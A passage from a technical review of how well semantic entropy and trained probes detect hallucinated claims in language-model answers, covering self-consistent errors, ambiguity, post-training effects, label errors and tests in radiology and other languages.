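Even a perfectly calibrated model sometimes gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. Among questions where 95% of the samples agree, the most common answer is wrong for one in twenty, and the score doesn't distinguish these errors from correct answers. Calibration also holds only for questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions, although they didn't test it. If people write down a myth more often than its correction, a model that predicts their text well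 will repeat the myth. Ma and colleagues argue that entropy represents uncertainty accurately only if the training data match the real world and the model matches the training data.

The tests also sampled from the start of each answer. Calibration could be worse in the middle of an answer, because the prefix then contains text that the model wrote, possibly with mistakes.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

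The most direct study of repeated errors is by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They have a model answer a question using greedy decoding. If the answer is wrong, they draw 15 more samples and test whether the answers in each pair entail each other. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

They drew these samples at temperature 0.5, which makes agreement more likely. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer is then 4%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it rises to 40%. Some of the errors counted as self-consistent in this study would therefore show some variation at temperature 1.

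Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share rises from 25% to 50%. A detector that relies on disagreement would then miss a larger share of the larger model's errors, even though that model makes fewer errors overall.

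The frequency of repeated errors depends on the model, the questions and the definition of a repeated error. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical answers in ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading-comprehension dataset. This count would miss errors that the model repeats in different words. In the Qwen3-14B data above, the samples mostly agreed on about a quarter of the false claims.

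To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
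| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy beat the other training-free methods at detecting inconsistent errors, but did worse than chance at detecting self-consistent ones. The second result is almost inevitable, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for having no variation. If every error scores zero and 10% of the correct answers score a little above zero, the AUROC is 0.45, since ties count as half. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the selection didn't use their scores. All of them, including the probes, did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors also seem to resemble correct answers inside the model.

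The proposed remedy is to let a second model read the answer. Different models often make different repeated errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same errors consistently. The researchers train one probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer and another on those of the second model, called the verifier. If the probes' error scores are *s<sub>M</sub>* and *s<sub>V</sub>*, the combined score is

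$$(1-\lambda)\, s_M + \lambda\, s_V$$

The weight λ is chosen on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other set of questions, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same set.

Much of the gain may come from using a larger model as the verifier. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the science answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of λ was 1, so the smaller model's own probe added nothing. Verifiers with three billion parameters helped less, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845. The verifier reads the answer only once, so it suits streaming better than repeated sampling does. But the probes need training answers labelled right or wrong, and a misconception that both models learned from similar text could still go undetected.

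Tan and colleagues don't know why these errors occur, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes. A learned misconception is the most obvious explanation, but a model can repeat a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, then put a short text in front of each question. One text sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. With the added text, the model got some of the questions wrong, although it had answered them correctly all six times before.

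The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. They also checked whether the same questions drew certain wrong answers after both texts, using semantic entropy and the base Mistral model on trivia questions. Of the questions with a certain wrong answer after at least one of the two texts, 16% had one after both. The overlap for randomly chosen wrong answers was 4%, so these errors are not just noise.

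Resampling with a new seed won't expose such an error if the misleading text stays in the prompt. Asking the question on its own, as suggested earlier for errors in the prefix, should work better because the model answers these questions correctly without the misleading text.

Simhi and colleagues excluded wrong answers that a model treats as true, so their results don't measure learned misconceptions. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) defines delusions as false answers with unusually high estimated confidence, whatever the cause, and reports that they persist even when the model receives evidence against them. If so, adding a correction to the prompt may not make the samples vary.

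### Correct answers that vary

Samples can also disagree because the question is unclear. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. More training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can't clarify the question. Ma and colleagues, however, use "aleatoric" for the randomness in the model's own generation.

As in the Hubble constant example, the score can also be high because the model's answers are split among several right ones. With *N* equally likely right answers, the entropy is ln *N* and the support fraction is 1/*N*. For five answers, the entropy is 1.61, higher than the 0.90 in the Marie Curie example, where the model's uncertainty was real.

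Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested this with 539 groups of three related questions. One question in each group has a single right answer. Another asks for any one of several right answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out information needed to answer it, so the researchers counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification.

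They measured how much of the possible gain from rejecting bad answers each method achieved, where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. The results are averages over five models:

| Questions in the test | Semantic entropy | Token probability | Confidence the model states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single right answer | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Several right answers | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Single right answer, plus unclear questions | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
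| All of these | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Semantic entropy became about a quarter less effective in each of the harder tests. All 16 methods got worse, so the weakness isn't limited to sampling. The models were about as accurate on questions with several right answers as on questions with one, so the loss on questions with several answers probably comes from the scores rather than from harder questions.

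When a question has several right answers, correct responses get higher scores, but when a question leaves out information, the score often stays low. The models almost never asked for clarification and often settled on one interpretation. If a user asks who won the championship without giving the year, a model may assume the same year in every sample. The samples then agree, so the score is low even if the user meant a different year.

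*MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with several right answers, provides similar evidence. The tested methods' AUROC fell much more on questions with several right answers than on merely ambiguous ones, probably because most ambiguous questions still ask for a single answer.

Other studies find that ambiguity seriously weakens the signal. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found that higher semantic entropy clearly went with more errors on unambiguous questions, but only weakly on ambiguous ones. One of its questions is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods perform nearly at random when there is ambiguity. According to Staliūnaitė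 and colleagues' summary of its proof, agreement between samples is guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question itself adds no uncertainty.

For example, suppose half the people who ask about mixed-up letters mean anagrams and half mean dyslexia. A model that reflects this split by giving each answer half the time has an entropy of 0.69. A model that has no information about dyslexia and always answers "anagram" has an entropy of zero, so it gets the better score.

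These findings are less contradictory than they seem, because ambiguity raises the score only when the model switches between interpretations. Whether it switches depends on the question and the model, so a developer can't correct for ambiguity just by moving the threshold.

The AmbigQA paper, which introduced a dataset of ambiguous questions, found ambiguity in more than half of the ordinary search queries it examined. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share in TriviaQA at about 16%, though most researchers treat its questions as having one answer. Some of the apparent failures of semantic entropy on TriviaQA may therefore come from ambiguous questions.

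A system could try to recognise ambiguity and interpret the score accordingly. Staliūnaitė and colleagues train one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then weight them by the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. For some measures, this improved the share of the possible gain by more than ten percentage points. The number of meaning clusters is little help in recognising ambiguity. On AmbigQA, it identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The correctness labels came from a judge model with only two billion parameters, so they may contain errors.

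Another approach is to change one source of variation at a time. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures semantic entropy separately across versions of the prompt, versions of the model, and repeated samples from one model. Disagreement that appears mainly when the prompt changes suggests an unclear question, and disagreement between versions of the model suggests a lack of knowledge. The sources overlap, though, because an ambiguous prompt can also make repeated samples vary more. Measuring all three for every span would take too long for streaming, but a system could check the user's question for ambiguity once, before it starts answering.

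Some answers that differ are also logically compatible. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so a strict two-way comparison puts them in separate clusters. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) proposes recording whether answers imply each other, are compatible or exclude each other, and counting only the last as disagreement. The two date answers would then no longer make the model look uncertain.

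Outputs vary most in stories and other open-ended writing. If a model samples the next sentence of a short story ten times, it may produce ten different events, and the entropy will be at its maximum although nothing is false. High entropy in this case is not evidence of hallucination in any ordinary sense.

Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering and warn that uncertainty may behave differently in creative writing. A sensible system would ignore invented events and check only claims about the real world, such as the date of a real battle in a historical novel.

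### How later training changes the signal

Most people use models that were further trained as assistants, and this training can make samples agree more often than they should. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many such models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family they compared, the base Mistral-7B and a version with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, were both fairly well calibrated. A version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, was much less well calibrated.

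This fits their theory. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it still rewards probabilities that match the data. DPO rewards preferred answers without requiring the model's confidence to match its accuracy.

Simhi and colleagues saw a similar change in wrong answers to questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly. When the child's text came before the question, about 20% of these wrong answers from the base Mistral model had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the assistant version, about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. A threshold that works for a base model may therefore miss many errors in the assistant built from it.

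Li and colleagues try to restore the variation with more fine-tuning. They first train the model on several answers to each question that mean the same thing but are worded differently. They can then apply DPO, using pairs in which the preferred response is a varied set of answers and the rejected one is a repetitive set.

The model learns to paraphrase from training answers that never differ in meaning. Li and colleagues report that after this training, its wording became more varied everywhere, but its answers diverged in meaning mainly when it was hallucinating. A model that knows a fact can probably reach it from many different openings, but if it doesn't know the fact, different openings may lead to different guesses.

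The tests covered three models and three sets of questions. On average, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.71 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with both steps. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the varied answers, already raised it to 0.74, so about half of the gain did not come from diversity. The results were also uneven, and on one dataset DPO alone lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.708 to 0.698. Each fine-tuned model also gives different answers and makes different errors, so the AUROCs were not all measured on the same mistakes.

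Compressing a model may change how often its answers agree when a prompt is reworded. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, studied this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They reworded each prompt several times, had the model answer every version with greedy decoding, and measured the share of answers that matched the most common one. This share averaged 23.8% for the full model and 55.9% after they removed 32% of its parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model. At the higher compression levels they report, the share was below 55.9%, at 46.4% with 46% of the parameters removed and 51.4% with 62% removed.

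More agreement didn't always mean better answers. When asked for the largest planet in ten different ways, the full model gave answers such as Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, none of them more than twice. The compressed model answered "the sun" six times. A detector that relies on agreement would rate this wrong answer as safer than the full model's scattered answers, some of which were right.

The study is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from a company that is developing the compression method, covers one model, and gives no accuracy figures alongside its main results. In a separate test with 50 prompts of each type, agreement rose only from 0.30 to 0.32 on arithmetic and fell from 0.44 to 0.23 on factual questions. Flouro and Chadwick describe the compressed model's factual answers as stable but wrong, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. They also define hallucination as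 instability, so a wrong answer that never changes doesn't count as one. They varied the prompt instead of the random seed, so they did not test how compression affects disagreement between sampled continuations.

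## How accurately the score finds errors

### Short answers

The best-known accuracy figures come from Farquhar and colleagues, who tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. Six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered all five sets of questions, which makes 30 combinations of model and dataset. The answers were about a sentence long. These are the average AUROCs:

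| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Supervised probe | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning gave semantic entropy a 0.10 advantage over plain entropy. Semantic entropy was also steady, averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

The supervised probe was a logistic regression trained to predict from the model's final hidden state whether an answer was right. It did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, but semantic entropy beat it even when they came from the same one. Farquhar and colleagues took this as a sign that confabulations are a major share of all errors, because a probe can in principle also detect errors that appear in every sample. This argument depends on the quality of the probe, since a weak one could lose to semantic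 entropy whatever kinds of error the models made.

### Entities in long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on much more detailed labels and tested them on long answers. They started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and added about ten times as many of their own. The new prompts cover specialist topics, biographies, research questions that call for references, and well-known American court cases. Every prompt asks for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so the answers probably contain more invented details than ordinary chatbot answers.

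Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted every entity without the "supported" label as hallucinated, so an obscure but true detail could count as an error if Claude found no evidence for it.

The linear probe reads each token's hidden state from a layer near the top of the model and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Since only one or two tokens in a false span may be wrong, the training loss has one term for tokens and one for whole spans:

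$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probe's estimate for token *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>s</sub>* are the labels of the token and the span, and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside entities.

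Suppose a false span has five tokens, and the probe gives 0.1 to the first four and 0.9 to the last. Before weighting, the token term averages 1.86 per token, but the span term is only 0.11 in total. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe shifts from learning from every token to learning mainly from the most informative one in each span.

A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. Training adjusts them together with the probe, so the model's hidden states change in ways that make hallucinations easier to detect.

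Both versions learned from about 25,000 labelled answers by five models. These are the AUROCs on answers by Llama-3.3-70B:

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Adapter-based probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

LongFact and HealthBench test entities in long answers, TriviaQA tests short answers, and MATH tests solutions to mathematics problems. The training data included no medical questions from HealthBench or problems from MATH.

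On LongFact, semantic entropy needed ten continuations per entity to match the AUROC of token entropy, which needs none. But at a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 39% of the hallucinated entities and token entropy caught 30%, so methods with equal AUROCs can still differ usefully in how many errors they catch. Semantic entropy had no such advantage with Llama-3.1-8B, where it caught 27% to token entropy's 29% and had a lower AUROC (0.72 compared with 0.74).

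The researchers also asked the models whether sentences in their own answers contained hallucinations. This gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

Adapters can make the model's writing worse, which matters in a live system because the adapted model would also write the answer. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-8B adapted with the default training settings beat the original only 34% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's next-token probabilities raised the win rate to 53% and lowered the AUROC on LongFact only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890.

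### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

Semantic entropy beat the probe by 0.10 in the 2024 tests, but the linear probe beat it by 0.15 on LongFact. The studies used different models, questions and labels, which could explain the reversal.

Answer length may be one reason the linear probe outperforms semantic entropy. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe led by only 0.01 on TriviaQA, which has short answers, but by 0.13 on LongFact, which has long ones. With Llama-3.3-70B, it led by 0.14 on TriviaQA and 0.15 on LongFact, so length explains little of the gap for that model.

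The short-answer test should also have suited semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues kept only the TriviaQA questions that a model got right in all five trial answers or wrong in all five. When a model gets a question right every time, its entropy is usually low, so the score would wrongly flag few correct answers.

The training data also differed. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, regardless of the number of training examples. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. The type of data seems to matter more than the quantity, since linear probes for three other models reached 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact after training on only 2,000 long answers each. Better labels may be why these probes did so much better than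 the one in the 2024 study, but this is an inference, because the tests did not compare the two probes on the same answers.

Both studies tested probes on data that differed from their training data. The 2024 probe got worse on unfamiliar datasets, but it had already lost the comparison on familiar ones, so the change in data can't be the main reason it did worse. The newer linear probe did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, though the change was fairly mild because both tests used long answers labeled by the same annotator. In contrast, the classifiers that Srey and colleagues trained fell behind semantic entropy on unfamiliar datasets.

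Topic drift, where the samples change the subject, is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it directly. Obeso and colleagues resampled from the text before each entity, without the questions that kept the samples in the 2024 biography test on one fact. Scoring the same entities with both procedures would show how much this difference matters.

In the mathematics tests, the samples couldn't drift because all ten solved the same problem and semantic entropy compared only their final answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy and the linear probe both scored 0.85, so drift may explain part of the probe's lead elsewhere. But the probe was still ahead with the 70B model, so drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

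Self-consistent errors may account for some of the rest, since Tan and colleagues found that they make up a larger share of errors in bigger models. Their finding fits the 70B model's results on short questions, although Obeso and colleagues didn't separate self-consistent errors from other errors.

### From AUROC to correct flags

A user who sees a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called precision, depends on how common errors are. If a share *p* of entities is false, and the detector catches a share *r* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the true ones, the precision is

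$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 entities are false and the false positive rate is 10%. The detector then wrongly flags 90 of the 900 true entities. At the recall measured on LongFact with the 70B model, semantic entropy catches 39 of the false ones, so 39 of its 129 flags are correct, or 30%. The adapter-based probe catches 72, so 44% of its flags are correct. The results change a lot with the share of false entities:

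| Share of entities that are false | Semantic entropy (recall 0.39) | Linear probe (recall 0.65) | Adapter-based probe (recall 0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 12% | 13% |
| 10% | 30% | 42% | 44% |
| 18.6% | 47% | 60% | 62% |
| 40% | 72% | 81% | 83% |

The third row uses the share of false spans that human checkers found in Qwen3-14B's answers. Every row uses the same recall and false positive rate, however common errors are, but these rates may differ between kinds of question.

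In an answer with 30 entities, three of them false, semantic entropy would flag about one of the false entities and the adapter-based probe about two. Each method would also wrongly flag about three true ones. On HealthBench, semantic entropy's recall was 0.26, so if 10% of entities were false, only 22% of the entities it flagged would be false. Obeso and colleagues consider even their best probes too unreliable for production use.

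### Errors in the labels

All these figures also depend on the labels. When Obeso and colleagues tested the labelling procedure on planted errors, it missed about a fifth of them because it never selected them as entities to check. It labelled the rest correctly.

The detector tests include only the entities that the procedure picked out, so errors the procedure missed don't count against any detector. A measured recall of 0.72 therefore covers only the errors that Claude noticed. If Claude noticed 80.6% of all errors, the same share as in the planted test, and the detector caught none of the rest, the true recall would be 0.58.

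The false positives may matter more. Suppose the procedure picks out 1,000 entities, of which 100 are false. It would label all 100 correctly but, at the 15.8% false positive rate from the same test, would also label 142 of the 900 true ones as hallucinated. Only 41% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would then be false. If the mistakes were random, even a perfect detector would get an AUROC of about 0.71 against these labels, because it would score the 142 mislabelled entities the same as the other true ones.

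The adapter-based probe scored 0.90, so something in this example must differ from the actual test. Errors may be much more common in these answers, or Claude may make fewer mistakes on them than on planted errors. The probe may also have learned Claude's habits, such as marking obscure citations as unsupported. That would give it an unfair advantage over semantic entropy, which didn't learn from the labels.

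Habits of this kind can't explain the probes' whole lead. With the 70B model, the probes also did better on TriviaQA and MATH, where the labels came from known correct answers rather than web searches. One person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the probes' AUROCs rose by only about 0.01, so the choice between the two Claude annotators makes little difference, though related models may share some mistakes.

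### Word overlap and answer length

Labels for short answers can be misleading too, particularly when a program compares words instead of meanings. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this problem in ROUGE-L, a common measure based on the longest sequence of words an answer shares with a reference answer. Researchers often count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3.

For example, if the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is the city of Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its nine words matches. Its ROUGE-L score is 0.2, so it counts as a hallucination. Any detector that gives high scores to long answers will then appear to detect errors.

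The researchers compared ROUGE-L and an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human judgments on 200 question–answer pairs, deliberately including many on which the two methods disagreed. Agreement with the human labels was 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for the judge. ROUGE-L probably does better on ordinary answers, which aren't selected for disagreement.

They then tested several detectors against both kinds of label, using three sets of questions and two models:

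| Detector and model | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| EigenScore, Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.66 |

With ROUGE-L, EigenScore looked slightly better than semantic entropy, but with the judge's labels semantic entropy was clearly better. Perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 in one test with Mistral. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%.

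EigenScore correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models. The correlations for semantic entropy were lower but still substantial, at 0.44 and 0.63. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length helps identify errors, but a word count can measure it with far less computation.

When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, using the judge's labels. Semantic entropy did better on average, at 0.77 and 0.73, but length matched or slightly beat it on some datasets. A new detector should therefore have to beat answer length as well as chance.

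Length could also affect scores for entities in long answers. Each entity gets the highest score among its tokens, so an entity with more tokens has more chances of a high score. Longer continuations can also differ in meaning in more ways.

### Small models and uneven tests

Semantic entropy did much worse in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions, and semantic entropy used five samples per question. Over all 600 answers, the score tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so Cherif reversed it, which gave an AUROC of 0.527 instead of 0.473. Asking the models to rate their own claims reached 0.688, and another measure of agreement between samples reached 0.638.

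Cherif suggests that small models repeat common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrase their answers in more varied ways when they are right. The results by subject don't fit this explanation well. If it were correct, the reversal should be strongest on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions, but the original score had an AUROC of 0.55 there, slightly better than chance. The strongest reversal was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, where the AUROC was 0.30. That figure depends on only five wrong answers out of 200.

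Combining the datasets causes another problem because their error rates differ widely. The models got 2.5% of the ARC-Challenge answers wrong, compared with 74% on Google search questions and 93% on TruthfulQA. If the samples vary more on ARC-Challenge, correct answers will have higher entropy overall, even if the score can't predict errors within any single dataset.

The same imbalance makes it hard to reuse a threshold on another dataset. Cherif chose thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA had an average F1 of only 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, where flagging every answer would score 0.05.

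### Results in other languages

Language models usually make more mistakes in languages with less training text. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors get worse in these languages by as much as the models do. The study used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

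On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a classifier trained on the models' internal activations in each language fell much less, from 0.79 in English to about 0.74 in Bengali and 0.70 in Urdu. The ratios in the paper imply that semantic entropy's AUROC changed by about 0.10 in Bengali and 0.12 in Urdu, presumably downwards.

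This comparison makes the detectors look more stable than they are, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The classifier beat chance by 0.29 in English but by only 0.20 in Urdu, a drop of nearly a third. The models' accuracy at question answering fell by about two-thirds, so detection still declined less.

The trained classifiers beat semantic entropy in all five languages, but they needed labelled answers in each one. Another version of the classifier, which reads the model's attention outputs, had an AUROC of 0.70 on Urdu questions about capitals when trained in Urdu, 0.67 when trained on all five languages together, and 0.52 when trained only in English. Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, but it does need a way to compare meanings in each language.

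Datta and colleagues compared meanings using multilingual embeddings, which may have grouped some contradictory answers together and made semantic entropy look weaker than it is. The correctness labels were also less reliable outside English. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. On questions about capitals, the program agreed with human judgment in 90% of the English cases checked, but only about 80% in each of the other languages. Most of its mistakes were correct answers marked wrong because their spelling differed from the reference. Some of the apparent decline in detection may therefore come from labeling errors.

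### Larger models

The comparisons of probes and semantic entropy in long answers used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. These are weaker than the strongest current systems, and existing results conflict on how detection accuracy changes as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues found little change in semantic entropy's AUROC between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, semantic entropy's AUROC was lower for Llama-3.3-70B than for Llama-3.1-8B on all four datasets, falling from 0.91 to 0.81 on TriviaQA but only by a tiny amount on LongFact. The linear probe's AUROC was higher for the larger model on all four. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the two were tested on different answers containing different errors.

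Developers of stronger models also often don't let outsiders read the models' internal activations. Outsiders can instead run a stronger model's answer through an open model and probe the open model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score for answers written by the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better overall, and errors in larger models' answers were harder for every probe to detect. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may lack the knowledge needed to identify some of a larger model's true claims as true. Using a small open model to monitor a much stronger one would have both disadvantages.

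## Whether the score indicates harm

Semantic variance gives evidence about whether a span is wrong. It does not measure how much harm the error would do, or whether accurate text would be dangerous. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a drug can have the same score, and correct instructions for making a weapon can have a score of zero.

### Error, severity and harmful content

The expected loss from a span is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of the error. Suppose that a model writes a drug dose and a film's release date, with costs in arbitrary units:

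| Span | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Release date | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |

The date is seven times as likely to be wrong, but the dose has about 140 times the expected loss. A system that ranked spans by semantic variance alone would check the date first. The harm from an error can't be estimated from the samples because it depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it, such as whether a dose is a detail in a novel or an instruction to a nurse.

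A claim with a low score can still have a large expected loss. In the human check of Qwen3-14B's answers, 5.8% of the claims on which the samples agreed most were false, compared with 87.6% of those on which they disagreed most. Assume that a wrong dose has a loss of 1,000 and a wrong release date has a loss of 1. If the same error rates applied to doses and release dates, a dose in the first group would have an expected loss of 58, and a release date in the second group would have an expected loss of 0.88.

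Severity also depends on what the right answer is. Suppose the model writes a dose of 100 mg, and eight of ten samples agree. The other two may both give 90 mg or both give 10 mg. The support fraction is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.50 in either case, although a tenfold overdose is far more dangerous than a slightly high dose. A system could weight each alternative by its cost instead:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_c p_c \, L(w, c)$$

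Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of samples with meaning *c*, and *L(w, c)* is the damage from acting on the written span *w* if *c* is true. If the damage is assumed to be 5 for the small overdose and 1,000 for the tenfold one, the expected losses are 1 and 200. This calculation treats each dose's share of the samples as the probability that the dose is right, which is reasonable only if the model is well calibrated on the subject.

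Some text is harmful because it is accurate, such as the home address of someone in hiding. If the model reliably gives the correct address, its samples will agree, so the most harmful output may have the lowest score.

### Evidence from medicine

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues warn in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* that fluent wrong answers from language models endanger patients.

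Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested whether the score could filter out a model's wrong answers to radiology questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered 706 questions about medical images. The researchers graded one answer per question, generated at temperature 0.1. They then sampled 15 more at temperature 1, had the same model group them by meaning, and withheld the answer if the entropy was above a threshold.

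The stricter of their two thresholds was 0.3, using base-10 logarithms, or 0.69 nats. This is less strict than it may sound. If nine samples give one diagnosis and six give another, the entropy is 0.29, so the answer still passes. The paper's figures for each dataset give these results at that threshold:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions still answered | 334 | 499 |
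| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 262 of 341 | 161 of 319 |
| Correct answers withheld | 110 of 365 | 46 of 387 |

The paper's abstract gives 63.8% instead of 68.3% for GPT-4.1, but the higher figure matches the 13.5-point gain in its results.

The filter removed more wrong answers than correct ones, but nearly a quarter of the GPT-4o answers it kept were wrong. It did worst on questions about abnormalities in the image, where errors could matter most because a missed abnormality could delay treatment. GPT-4.1 answered only 12.8% of these 125 questions correctly, and 28 of the 31 answers the filter let through were wrong. The model's accuracy was much higher on questions about the type of scan, at 83.2% before filtering and 85.2% after, but a radiologist would probably notice a mislabelled scan anyway.

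The test was also easier than clinical work. Each image was a single two-dimensional picture, and people had already picked out the key slice for the scans from routine examinations. The answers were short, and semantic entropy did poorly on the long medical answers in HealthBench. Wienholt and colleagues estimate the cost at about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, including $0.61 for comparing every pair of answers in both directions.

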